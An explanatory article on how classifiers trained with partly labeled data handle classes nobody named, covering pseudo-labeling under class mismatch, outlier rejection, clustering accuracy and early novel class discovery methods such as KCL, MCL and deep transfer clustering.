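# What models learn from unlabeled data containing categories the designers never specified

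## Labeled classes, unlabeled data and the classes nobody named

Category discovery is a branch of machine learning that deals with data containing classes nobody has named. Its systems learn from two collections at once, a smaller one in which people have labeled every example with its class and a larger one with no labels. Because nobody has gone through the larger collection, it may contain classes that are missing from the smaller one. A model trained on both may assign examples of these classes to the classes it has labels for. It may also gather them into new groups, based either on the distinctions a specialist would make or on some property nobody had considered, such as the color of the background.

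Herbaria, which are collections of dried, pressed plants, face this problem on a large scale. In *Generalized Category Discovery*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) put the number of plant species known to science at roughly 400,000 and the number still to be discovered at around 80,000. By hand, it takes about 35 years to get from collecting a plant to describing its species. A botanist might have a cabinet of sheets labeled with species names and a far bigger stack of unsorted sheets. The cabinet is the labeled set and the stack is the unlabeled pool. A species with any sheets in the cabinet is a known class (papers also say "old", "seen" or "base"). A species that appears only in the stack is a novel class ("new" or "unseen"). A class mismatch occurs whenever the cabinet and the stack do not hold the same species.

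Vaze and colleagues turned this situation into a test with Herbarium19, a dataset of photographed herbarium sheets. Their version has 683 species. The model receives about 8,900 labeled images covering 341 of the species, plus some 25,400 unlabeled images covering all 683. The other 342 species count as novel only because the researchers hid their names, which botanists had given them long before. *Novel Class Discovery*, a survey by Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues (2023), describes this as the usual procedure in the field. Researchers need the names to check the model's answers. The "unknown" part of a benchmark therefore comes from data that people have already divided into tidy classes, whereas a real stack of unsorted plants may not divide so neatly.

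### From an image to a class

A neural network converts an image from a grid of pixel values into a vector, often several hundred numbers long, called the image's representation. Training adjusts the network so that inputs that are alike for the task get vectors that lie close together. Two photographs of the same fern can then have nearby representations even if almost none of their pixels match.

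A classifier on top of the representation computes one score per class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_k is the score for class k and the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three ferns become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These always add up to one, so a classifier built for three ferns divides all the probability among them, even if the sheet holds a moss.

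Many classifiers in this field compute the scores from prototypes, vectors that each stand for one class. The score for a class is the similarity between its prototype and the representation of the input. Wen, Zhao and Qi (2022), in *Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery*, create one prototype for every class, known or novel, and initialize them all randomly. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divide it by a small constant (the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities) and apply the softmax. Training then adjusts the prototypes.

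A pseudo-label is a label that the model itself assigns to an unlabeled example and then trains on. In the recipe of *FixMatch* (2020), the model first classifies a lightly altered copy of an image. If the most probable class exceeds a confidence threshold, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the model learns to predict it for a heavily altered copy of the same image. The recipe is still a common base. Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, write the loss for one unlabeled image as

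1[max(p_w) > τ] · H(p_s, p̂_w)

p_w and p_s are the predicted probabilities for the lightly and heavily altered copies, p̂_w is the pseudo-label, and τ is the threshold. H is the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a prediction that departs from its target. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an image with a low-confidence prediction contributes nothing. The formula has no term for whether the image's true class is among the options.

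Clustering sorts examples into groups without any labels, and k-means is the best-known method. The user must choose the number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k points as provisional centers. It assigns each example's representation to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of the representations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The result depends on which examples are close together in the representation. Troisemaine and colleagues give the example of a clustering method that divides pictures of birds, flowers and fish by dominant color, which is a statistically sound grouping.

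When labels are scarce, representations increasingly come from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on a task built from the data alone. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey, sorts the methods for images into three kinds. Contrastive methods pull two altered views of one image together and push different images apart. Non-contrastive methods match the two views without pushing anything apart. In masked modeling, the network reconstructs hidden parts of the image. Vaze and colleagues began with a network that other researchers had trained with a non-contrastive method on ImageNet, a large photo collection, without using its labels.

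### Four settings

Researchers distinguish four settings by how the classes in the labeled set, Y_L, compare with those in the unlabeled pool, Y_U, and by how they want novel classes handled.

| Setting | Relation of the classes | Task for novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semi-supervised learning | Y_U = Y_L | none exist |
| Open-set semi-supervised learning | the pool holds known and novel classes | detect and reject |
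| Novel class discovery | Y_U and Y_L share no class | divide into classes |
| Generalized category discovery | Y_U contains all of Y_L and more | divide into classes, and recognize the known ones |

Ordinary semi-supervised learning assumes that every unlabeled example belongs to one of the labeled classes. It therefore uses the unlabeled data only to sharpen the boundaries between those classes.

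Open-set semi-supervised learning drops that assumption and treats the novel classes as a nuisance. Saito, Kim and Saenko (2021), in *OpenMatch*, call examples of novel classes outliers and motivate their method by the harm these do: a *FixMatch*-style learner risks giving them pseudo-labels of known classes, which lowers accuracy on the known classes themselves. Their model outputs either a known class or the single word "outlier". For the botanist this would produce one heap of rejected sheets, with fifty undescribed species lying in it side by side. (Open-set recognition, a related task, also rejects unknown inputs. In its usual form, as Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, describe it, the training data contain only labeled known classes, and the strangers arrive at test time.)

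Novel class discovery aims to find the classes in an unlabeled pool that contains only novel ones, using the known classes to teach the model what a class looks like. If labeled herbarium sheets show that leaf shape separates species and the age of the paper does not, the model may be able to apply that distinction to species without labels. Troisemaine and colleagues trace this research problem to a 2018 article by Hsu and others, and note that evaluations of novel class discovery ignore accuracy on the known classes. A practical drawback is that somebody must first remove every known species from the unlabeled sheets.

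Generalized category discovery does not require this sorting. Vaze and colleagues introduced it, arguing that one usually cannot tell in advance whether a new image belongs to a labeled class. Cao and others published much the same task at about the same time as "open-world semi-supervised learning", and He, Liu and Han (2025) treat the two names as equivalent in their survey, *Category Discovery*. The task can use exactly the same data as open-set semi-supervised learning, both cabinet and stack, but its goal is to assign every unlabeled sheet to a species, old or new. Most work in both discovery settings also assumes that the number of novel classes is given, although a botanist could not supply that number.

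### Clustering accuracy

A model that discovers groups cannot name them. It returns "group 1" and "group 2", and the numbering is arbitrary, so an evaluator who holds the true classes has to decide which group stands for which class before counting anything as right or wrong. Clustering accuracy settles this in the model's favor. It pairs groups and classes one to one in whatever way makes the most examples correct, and reports the share that comes out correct:

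ACC = max over p of (1/M) Σ_i 1[y_i = p(ŷ_i)]

M is the number of examples in the pool, y_i is the true class of example i, ŷ_i is its group, and p is a pairing of groups with classes.

Suppose the model has divided 100 sheets from two undescribed ferns into two groups, and a specialist later identifies them all.

| | Fern A | Fern B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Group 2 | 45 | 15 |

If group 1 stands for fern A and group 2 for fern B, then 10 + 15 = 25 sheets are correct. With the opposite pairing, 30 + 45 = 75 are correct. Clustering accuracy uses the pairing with more correct sheets, so it is 75%.

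With two classes and two groups there are two pairings, and their scores add up to 100%, so the better one scores at least 50%. The 75% in the example is therefore halfway between the worst possible result and a perfect one. With K classes and K groups the minimum is 1/K, because the average score over all pairings is 1/K and the best pairing cannot score below the average. For the 683 species of Herbarium19 the minimum is negligible, but there are too many pairings to try them all, so evaluators use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without doing so.

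In generalized category discovery, Vaze and colleagues compute one pairing over all classes, then report accuracy separately for known and novel classes. This became the standard protocol, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* that some mistakes can count as successes under this pairing.

### Three senses of having a category

The claim that a trained model "has" a category for one of the undescribed ferns could mean three things. The classifier may have an output slot for that fern, the sheets of that fern may form a cluster in the representation, or the network may contain a feature that tracks the fern and on which the output depends. Any of these can be true without the others, and they call for different evidence.

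A designer can give a model an output slot for a class it hasn't learned. The classifier of Wen and colleagues, for example, contains a prototype for each novel class before it has processed any images. Labels tie each known class to its slot, but a novel class could occupy any of the remaining slots. Wang and colleagues call these slots exchangeable, because swapping two of them changes only the numbering. The examples assigned to a novel slot determine what it represents, and it may stay empty or collect a mixture of species.

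A network can separate classes that its training labels merge. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. They trained an image network on the five merged labels until it made no training errors. Its representations formed five tight clusters, but the two original classes were still separate within each cluster. The researchers ran k-means within each merged class to reconstruct ten labels, then trained a simple classifier on these. It reached 93% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, nearly matching the same architecture trained on all ten labels from the start. The setup made the original classes easier to recover, because the researchers asked for exactly two groups per merged class and airplanes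 look very little like dogs. Classes that look alike, such as two similar species of fern, would be harder to separate.

A representation can also contain enough information to distinguish classes and still cluster poorly, because a classifier trained on labels can draw a boundary between points that k-means would group together. Vaze and colleagues compared two networks with self-supervised training, an older convolutional design and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). In an earlier test, other researchers had trained a simple classifier on each representation with ImageNet labels, and the networks differed by roughly 3%. When Vaze and colleagues ran k-means on the images of CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 classes, clustering accuracy was 34% for the older design and 52% for the transformer.

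The word "feature" has several current meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists, among others, a single neuron, a direction in representation space, a component of a circuit and a unit of a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to break the first one's activity into inspectable parts). In any of these senses, a feature may track a category without the network using it. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the representation. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the representation, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. In the herbarium,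 one would erase whatever distinguishes two ferns in the representation and see whether the model's output for them changes.

Information can be readable from a model even when the model doesn't use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models of the time to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the models' initial word vectors, which earlier training had shaped.

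Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read from a model's activity and what affects the model's answer. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then copied internal activity from one image's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing the activity at those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but replacing their activity could change the answer from one to two. The study covered one network on artificial pictures, with 20 image pairs for the copying test, so it shows that both mismatches can occur but not how often they do.

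*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) gives a larger count of how often models learn and use a property. It covers 945 combinations of a signal property, a task and a model trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In 68.6% of them, a probe could read the property from the model and the model used it. In 21.1%, the property was readable but not used, and in the remaining 10.4% the probe did not find it. These are measured properties of a signal, such as its strength in a frequency band, so the proportions may be quite different for categories like species.

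## How examples of unknown classes are absorbed into known ones

A classifier with outputs only for known classes has no way to indicate that an image belongs to none of them. It gives one of the known classes the highest score whatever the image shows, and semi-supervised learning then trains the model to be more confident in that prediction. The model can therefore learn to classify images of a novel class as a known one, even though nobody labeled any examples of the novel class.

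### One moss among three ferns

The three-fern classifier might give a moss on an unlabeled sheet the same probabilities as in the earlier example, with fern A highest at 0.67. These probabilities mean only that the network scores the moss as more like fern A than like the other two ferns.

Entropy minimization, one of the older ways to use unlabeled data, adds the following loss for every unlabeled image:

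−Σ_k p_k log p_k

The loss is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. For the moss it is 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Raising the highest score lowers the loss. If gradient descent acts directly on the three scores with a step size of 1, the first step raises fern A's probability from 0.67 to 0.75, and the sixth brings it to 0.96. In a real network, training changes the weights, which also changes the scores of other images. The loss depends only on the model's own probabilities, so minimizing it makes the model more confident whether its guess is right or wrong.

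In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) tried this loss on a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane. After 1,000 training steps, the network was extremely confident at every point. They explain that it could become this confident just by making its scores larger.

Pseudo-labeling waits until the model is confident. Its loss for one unlabeled image is

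1[max(p) > τ] · H(p, p̂)

Here p is the prediction and p̂ the pseudo-label made from it, with the threshold τ and the cross-entropy H as before. *FixMatch* sets τ to 0.95, so the moss, at 0.67, contributes nothing for now, but the threshold may only delay its use in training. Cross-entropy on the labeled ferns falls as the correct score pulls further ahead of the others, so scores tend to grow during training. If the moss's scores triple to 6, 3 and 0, the probability of fern A becomes 0.9503 and the moss passes the threshold, even though the ranking of the three ferns is unchanged and the model has learned nothing about mosses. *FixMatch* describes this gradual admission of images as a natural curriculum that arises without extra effort, which is a fair description when every image belongs to a known class.

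The strength of the pseudo-label's effect then depends on the method. Plain pseudo-labeling compares the prediction with a target made from that same prediction, so the loss for the moss is only −ln 0.95, or 0.05. *FixMatch* uses the same form of loss, but takes the target from a lightly altered copy of the image and the prediction from a heavily altered one. If the heavily altered copy still gets a probability of 0.67 for fern A, the loss is 0.41, eight times as large. A training step of size 1 on the scores raises fern A's score by one minus its probability, which is 0.33 here and 0.05 in plain pseudo-labeling. In *FixMatch*, that step raises the heavily altered copy's probability for fern A from 0.67 to 0.77. *FixMatch* gives this loss the same weight as the ordinary loss on labeled images, and each training step uses seven unlabeled images for every labeled one.

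When a model trains on a pseudo-label that calls a moss fern A, it becomes more likely to label similar mosses as fern A too. Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied this feedback loop on CIFAR-10. The six animal classes were known, with 400 labeled images each, and the four vehicle classes were unknown. A model trained only on the labeled animals spread its pseudo-labels for unlabeled animals evenly over the six classes, but its pseudo-labels for vehicles were uneven from the start. They then alternated between assigning pseudo-labels and training on them. When the unlabeled pool contained only vehicles, the final model put almost all the vehicles in the test set into one animal class, along with many animals from the other five classes.

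Han and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference between animals and vehicles. When the model mislabels an unlabeled cat, training on the labeled cats helps correct the error, but there are no labeled trucks to do the same when it labels a truck as an animal. The model therefore keeps assigning trucks to whichever animal class started with the most, until that class dominates the loss and the model gets worse at classifying real animals too.

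### The evidence from 2018 and the objection to it

When labeled and unlabeled data contain the same classes, the unlabeled data can help a great deal. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Oliver and colleagues reduced test error from 20.3% with labeled data alone to 13.1% with the best semi-supervised method they tested. They doubted that people would get such a good match in practice. For example, someone who wants a model to recognize ten faces might add a large collection of strangers' portraits, which probably includes none of the ten.

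Researchers trained models to tell the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 apart, using 2,400 labeled images and a pool of unlabeled ones. The pool always contained four classes, and the researchers varied how many of them were vehicles instead of animals, from one (25% mismatch) to all four (100%). Every method got worse as the mismatch grew. At high mismatch, adding the unlabeled data gave some methods a higher error than training on the labeled images alone. The researchers had tuned the training settings on pools without mismatch and did not retune them here, and they note that retuning might have narrowed the gap.

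Later work took this result as a warning that novel classes are harmful. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, object that such experiments change two things at once, because each novel image added to a pool of fixed size replaces a known-class image. They point out that when 60% of the pool is novel, it has lost 60% of its known-class images, and that this loss alone might lower accuracy.

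The objection holds for the downward slope, but it does not explain results worse than the labeled-only baseline. That baseline also uses no unlabeled images of known classes, so a shortage of them cannot push a model below it. The novel images, or training settings chosen for a different pool, must be responsible.

### Adding novel images without removing known ones

He and colleagues kept the number of known-class images in the pool constant and added novel ones. For CIFAR-10, the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) were known and the last five novel. They varied the share of the 25,000 available novel images in the pool from zero to 100%. The models had 100 labeled images and were tested only on known classes. The paper does not report what share of the available known-class images was in the pool. It was probably 20%, or about 5,000 images, because a companion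 experiment that varies this share gives almost identical accuracies at that value.

The researchers ran fifteen methods three times at each setting. These are the accuracies of some of the methods, in percent. A model trained only on the labeled images scored 61.7.

| Method | No novel images | 20% of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 54.7 | 36.5 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 72.3 | 44.0 |
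| UDA | 64.5 | 62.1 | 55.2 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 67.7 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| MixMatch | 73.1 | 70.8 | 67.6 |
| ICT | 61.8 | 61.9 | 62.1 |

FreeMatch and FlexMatch extend FixMatch by adjusting the confidence threshold during training. UDA and MixMatch train the model to make consistent predictions for altered copies of the same image. ICT blends pairs of images and trains the model to match its prediction for each blend to the same blend of the predictions for the two original images.

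Thirteen of the fifteen methods that He and colleagues tested lost accuracy when the unlabeled pool contained novel classes, and six ended below the labeled-only baseline. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that novel classes do not necessarily harm a model and can even improve it. The two methods that stayed level, ICT and UASD, both scored 61.8% with a clean pool. They had gained almost nothing from unlabeled data, so they had little accuracy to lose. Plain pseudo-labeling is better evidence of robustness, since it gained six points from the clean pool and kept almost four of them. He and colleagues attribute this to its very small loss on unlabeled images, which matches the moss calculation.

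*FixMatch* scored oddly low with a clean pool. The original paper reported 88.6% on all ten classes with only 40 labels, but here, on five classes with 100 labels, the method did no better than the labeled-only baseline. He and colleagues used a different network and software package, so their setup may account for part of its collapse.

The companion experiment supports their objection that earlier tests, which used a pool of fixed size, combined two effects, both of which are large. With the number of novel images held constant, raising the share of known-class images from zero to 100% took FixMatch from 41.9% to 60.3% and FlexMatch from 62.6% to 75.6%.

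On CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes and 1,000 labels, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 17.6% and FlexMatch's from 44.3% to 31.7%. UDA's rose from 38.0% to 39.6%, one of the few improvements, but was still below the 42.2% from labeled data alone. The effects were smaller on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes of larger photographs, where FixMatch dropped from 28.2% to 25.4%. On news articles, accuracy rose or fell by around ten points between neighboring settings, which makes any trend hard to see.

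### Does resemblance to the known classes matter?

He et al. added 5,000 images from a single class to the unlabeled pool, using either one of the novel CIFAR-10 classes or one of the digits in MNIST. For most methods the digits did more damage, even though a model could more easily mistake a frog than a handwritten digit for a known class such as bird or cat. FlexMatch scored 77.0% with a clean pool, between 64% and 68% with a CIFAR-10 class added, and between 59% and 62% with a digit added. FixMatch, by contrast, improved with every digit, from 61.2% to about 70%. With a CIFAR-10 class added, it scored between 50% and 71%, depending on the class.

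The paper draws two conclusions from such comparisons that are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, classes closer to the known ones do less damage, but according to the appendix, more distant classes have a smaller impact of any kind. The tables support the appendix only in a narrow sense. When the pool contains digits, changing which digits or how many different ones it includes makes little difference, but for most methods accuracy stays lower than with CIFAR-10 classes.

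Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, used the controlled design but got a different result. All ten CIFAR-10 classes were known, with 40 labels in total. The pool always contained 50,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, to which the researchers added up to 50,000 other images. The table gives accuracy in percent for the clean pool and for pools that were half CIFAR-100 photographs or half SVHN images (photographed house numbers).

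| Method | Clean pool | Half CIFAR-100 | Half house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.3 | 62.5 | 70.5 |
| FlexMatch | 79.2 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| SoftMatch | 72.7 | 60.0 | 68.8 |

In this experiment, the similar images clearly did more harm with all three methods. Digits did less harm to *FixMatch* in both papers, but the results differ for FlexMatch and SoftMatch (a variant that replaces the hard threshold with weights). He and colleagues added a single class at a time and a tenth as many images, which may explain the difference, but nobody has varied these factors separately. There is not yet a good general rule for which kind of unknown class does more harm.

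Even this design does not control how many known-class images the model processes during training. Each step used 448 unlabeled images regardless of the size of the pool, so when half the pool was novel, the model processed half as many known-class images. This dilution cannot explain most of the drop in *FixMatch*'s performance with CIFAR-100, however, because house numbers diluted the pool just as much and lowered performance by less than one point.

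Accuracy on known classes can also stay level while the model absorbs novel images. Chen and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over the unlabeled images and measured how far this average was from an even spread over the classes, with zero meaning perfectly even. When house numbers made up half of the unlabeled images, the figure for *FixMatch* rose from 0.14 to 0.55, although accuracy barely changed. They interpreted this as hidden deterioration. The rise may also mean something more modest, because the average includes the house numbers themselves, which the model had to assign to known classes and evidently assigned to only a few.

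Most of the novel images did not receive pseudo-labels, though. In the last ten epochs of training, house numbers passed the confidence threshold at about 3% of the rate of known-class images. The figure for CIFAR-100 photographs was about 2%, yet they lowered *FixMatch*'s performance by nine points. Such a low rate late in training seems unlikely to have caused so large a loss. Many more novel images may have passed the threshold earlier, when what the model had learned about each class came mainly from four labeled examples.

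### Keeping novel examples out

The obvious remedy is to find the novel examples and exclude them from training, or reduce their influence. DS3L, a method from 2020, gives every unlabeled image a weight. An inner optimization trains the model using the current weights, and an outer one adjusts them so that the trained model does better on the labeled data. An image whose pseudo-label makes the model worse at recognizing labeled ferns should end up with little weight.

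Chen and colleagues tested DS3L but describe it differently, as weighting images by their similarity to the center of each class. It did no better than *FixMatch*. When half the pool came from CIFAR-100, DS3L's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 61.6%, while that of *FixMatch* fell from 71.3% to 62.5%. Because the descriptions differ, these results may be weak evidence about the original method.

OpenMatch (Saito et al., 2021) rejects outliers by adding a yes-or-no classifier for each known class. Unlike softmax probabilities, the "yes" probabilities from these classifiers do not have to add up to one. For the moss, they could be 0.3 for fern A, 0.1 for fern B and 0.05 for fern C. The model would reject the sheet because even the classifier for the most likely fern gives "yes" a probability below 0.5. An extra loss keeps these probabilities stable when the image changes slightly, and only images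 the model accepts are used for *FixMatch*-style training.

In the controlled test by He and colleagues, this protection failed. OpenMatch started at 71.3% on CIFAR-10, fell below the labeled-only baseline as soon as a fifth of the novel images entered the pool, and ended at 47.3%. It lost 24 points, almost the same as *FixMatch*, which has no outlier detector. On CIFAR-100 it was below the baseline even with no novel images in the pool. The detector has to learn to recognize novel images from the same few labels as the classifier, so it may be least reliable where it is needed.

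Some of these figures probably reflect poor settings. On ImageNet-100, OpenMatch scored only 5.2% even with no novel images, while most other methods scored between 24% and 30%. Poor settings are a less likely explanation for its CIFAR-10 result, because there it worked well until novel images were added.

Newer methods try to reduce the overconfidence that leads models to accept images of unknown classes as known ones. According to Yuan and colleagues, CaliMatch (2025) calibrates both the classifier and the outlier detector during training, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are correct closer to 90% of the time.

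### Giving novel examples a place of their own

Discarding novel images means losing whatever the model could have learned from them. To find out how much that might be, Han and colleagues filled the pool entirely with novel images and labeled them in three ways. First they assigned each novel class to a different known class, so that, for example, all ships counted as birds and all trucks as cats. Then they put every novel image into one extra class. Finally they used the true novel classes. The table compares the accuracy on the known classes, in percent, with that of a model that ignored the pool.

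| Dataset (known/novel classes) | Pool ignored | Assigned to known classes | One extra class | True novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6/4) | 76.2 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| SVHN (6/4) | 88.3 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (50/50) | 58.7 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 63.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet (100/100) | 39.1 | 34.9 | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| ImageNet-100 (50/50) | 48.1 | 45.6 | 49.6 | 56.0 |

Absorption hurt performance on every dataset, even when all examples of an unknown class, such as ships, went to the same known class. The researchers tried ten random assignments and reported the best. Giving the unknown examples a single extra class added at most about two points, while giving them their true classes added three to eight, even though the test didn't include those classes. Han and colleagues think that distinctions among novel classes carry over to known ones, so a model that learns to tell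 airplanes from trucks by their wings also learns something useful about birds and dogs.

No real system has the true labels of its novel images, so these gains are a target. Two methods from 2023 and 2024, IOMatch and SCOMatch, gather suspected novel images in one extra class, the option with the smaller gain in the table. Han and colleagues chose the option with the larger gain, which uses several extra classes. Their model first counts its confident pseudo-labels for each known class and cuts every class down to the size of the smallest. If ferns A, B and C have 900, 100 and 80 pseudo-labels, each keeps 80. Novel images tend to be assigned to the same known class, so the cut removes many of them as well as balancing the classes. The model then treats low-confidence images as novel and clusters them into the extra classes. The researchers report better accuracy than with labeled data alone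 at every degree of mismatch.

Yuan and colleagues (2026) replace the softmax probabilities with evidence. For each of C known classes the classifier outputs an amount of evidence e_c, which cannot be negative, and the uncertainty is

u = C / Σ_c (e_c + 1)

A clear picture of fern A might produce evidence of 27, 0 and 0, which gives an uncertainty of u = 3/30 = 0.1. A moss with evidence of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 gets u = 3/3.8, or about 0.79. Softmax expresses this difference less directly because it keeps only the relative sizes of the classes' probabilities and loses the total. During training, the prototypes of the known classes spread out evenly around a central point, the hub, and the model moves the representations of highly uncertain images toward it, which gives novel images a place outside the known classes. The method beat the best earlier ones by up to 3.25% on five image datasets. Some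 of that gain may come from the method's separate handling of class imbalance, since the pools in these tests contained far more images of some classes than of others.

If the classes form a tree, the model can also give a less specific answer. In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) let a pseudo-label name a whole branch of the tree. An undescribed fern could be labeled "some fern" rather than fern A, a correct label that the model can safely learn from. A further mechanism, age-gating, limits overconfident pseudo-labels. On iNaturalist19, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the method matched a fully supervised model while using only 20 labeled images per class. Someone must supply the tree, and the method places a novel species in the right branch without separating it from other novel species there.

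He and colleagues also ran their controlled test on ORCA and SORL, two methods that have slots for novel classes and try to separate them. Both models improved with the same kinds of images that hurt *FixMatch*. As the share of novel images in the pool rose from 20% to 100%, accuracy on the known classes rose from 51.2% to 68.2% for ORCA and from 50.2% to 72.9% for SORL. Both started well below the labeled-only baseline of 61.7% and finished above it. Accuracy on the novel classes rose from 63.1% to 75.0% for ORCA and from 70.9% to 88.8% for SORL. Slots alone do not guarantee these gains, since a model that has them can still assign novel images to the known classes.

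## How a model groups classes it has no labels for

Novel class discovery avoids absorption because its unlabeled pool contains no known classes. But the model has no labels to train on for the novel classes, so the algorithm has to produce a substitute.

The methods that shaped this field appeared between 2017 and 2021. Newer methods have surpassed their accuracy, but several of their components are still in use.

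### Same class or different class

The label "fern A" is useless for an undescribed moss, but we can ask whether any two plants belong to the same species. Hsu, Lv and Kira (2017), in *Learning to cluster in order to transfer across domains and tasks*, used this question to transfer knowledge from known classes to novel ones. This is the field's founding article, dated 2018 but first released a few months earlier. They first trained a network on pairs of labeled images to predict whether both belong to the same class. They then froze it, applied it to pairs of unlabeled images and rounded each answer to "same" or "different". Finally, they trained a second network, with one output per group, to sort the unlabeled images consistently with these answers.

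The loss compares the second network's output probabilities for two images, P and Q, by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is zero if the distributions P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different. For a "same" pair, the loss is D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P). For a "different" pair, the loss is the sum of max(0, 2 − D) over the two divergences, which pushes the distributions apart until each divergence reaches 2. The method is called KCL, after this loss.

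KCL has a weakness. Suppose there are two groups and the network outputs (0.5, 0.5) for both images of a "same" pair. The distributions match, so the loss is zero, even though the network has not put either image in a group. Hsu, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels*, replaced the divergence with the probability that both images fall in the same group:

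ŝ = Σ_c p_c q_c

The loss is −log ŝ for a "same" pair and −log(1 − ŝ) for a "different" one. For the two undecided images, ŝ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss for a "same" pair approaches zero only if both distributions concentrate on the same group. This version is called MCL.

To compare the losses, Hsu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with correct verdicts for every pair. With a 101-layer network, the test error was 79.9% for KCL, 5.6% for MCL, and 6.5% for training on ordinary class labels. With MCL, correct pair verdicts can evidently replace class labels, at least when there are ten classes. The researchers suspect that KCL gets stuck in poor solutions like the undecided one. This fits their result with another network, where pretraining on 4,000 class labels cut KCL's error from 81.1% to 10.3%.

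In discovery, a network that was never trained on the novel classes predicts whether two images belong to the same class. The 2017 experiments used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 964 known characters and 659 novel ones. The network recognized 93% of the true matches among the novel characters, but only 39% of the pairs it predicted to be matches were correct. KCL still reached a clustering accuracy of 82.4%. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a batch of 100 images produces so many pairs that the errors cancel out or the correct predictions outweigh them. They also introduced errors on purpose in a test with handwritten digits. Clustering still worked when more than half of the matching pairs were marked as different, but it could fail completely when more than half of the different pairs were marked as matching.

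Most of KCL's gain over k-means probably came from having a good representation. K-means scored 21.7% on the same characters when it worked with raw images, but 77.2% when later researchers ran it on a representation trained on the known characters. The ImageNet results suggest the same explanation. With 882 known classes and 30 novel ones, k-means on a trained representation scored 71.9%, KCL 73.8% and MCL 74.4%.

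Both methods assume that whatever makes two images match in the known classes also makes them match in the novel ones. They do not require the classes to be equally large or the exact number of classes to be known. With 100 outputs for the 30 novel ImageNet classes, MCL still scored 71.5%, whereas k-means fell to 34.5%. Training on predictions of whether two images match does not push the network to use the extra outputs.

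### Deep transfer clustering

The labeled data limits how well the pair network works. In *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering*, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2019) tested KCL and MCL on CIFAR-100 with 80 known and ten novel classes. KCL scored 27.4% and MCL 32.7%, while k-means on a representation trained on the known classes scored 66.2%. The researchers' own method, deep transfer clustering (DTC), uses no pair network and transfers knowledge only through the representation.

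DTC begins by training a network on the known classes and removing its classifier. It computes representations for the pool, reduces them to K dimensions, where K is the number of novel classes, and uses k-means to find K initial centers. Each image then gets a soft assignment, a probability for every center:

p(k|i) ∝ (1 + ‖z_i − μ_k‖² / α)^(−(α+1)/2)

z_i is the representation of image i, μ_k is the center of group k, and α controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. With α = 1, the expression is simply 1 / (1 + squared distance). If a sheet's squared distances to two centers are 1 and 4, the values are 1/2 and 1/5, which rescale to probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29.

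The algorithm then makes its own training target from these probabilities:

q(k|i) ∝ p(k|i)² / Σ_j p(k|j)

Squaring the probabilities makes the assignment more confident. If both groups have the same total probability over the pool, the targets for the sheet are 0.86 and 0.14. Dividing by each group's total probability counteracts the growth of large groups. If the first group's total is three times the second's, the targets become 0.68 and 0.32, slightly less confident than the current assignment. Training adjusts both the network and the centers to reduce the divergence between the current assignments, q, and the targets, p. After each pass through the data, the algorithm computes new targets and repeats.

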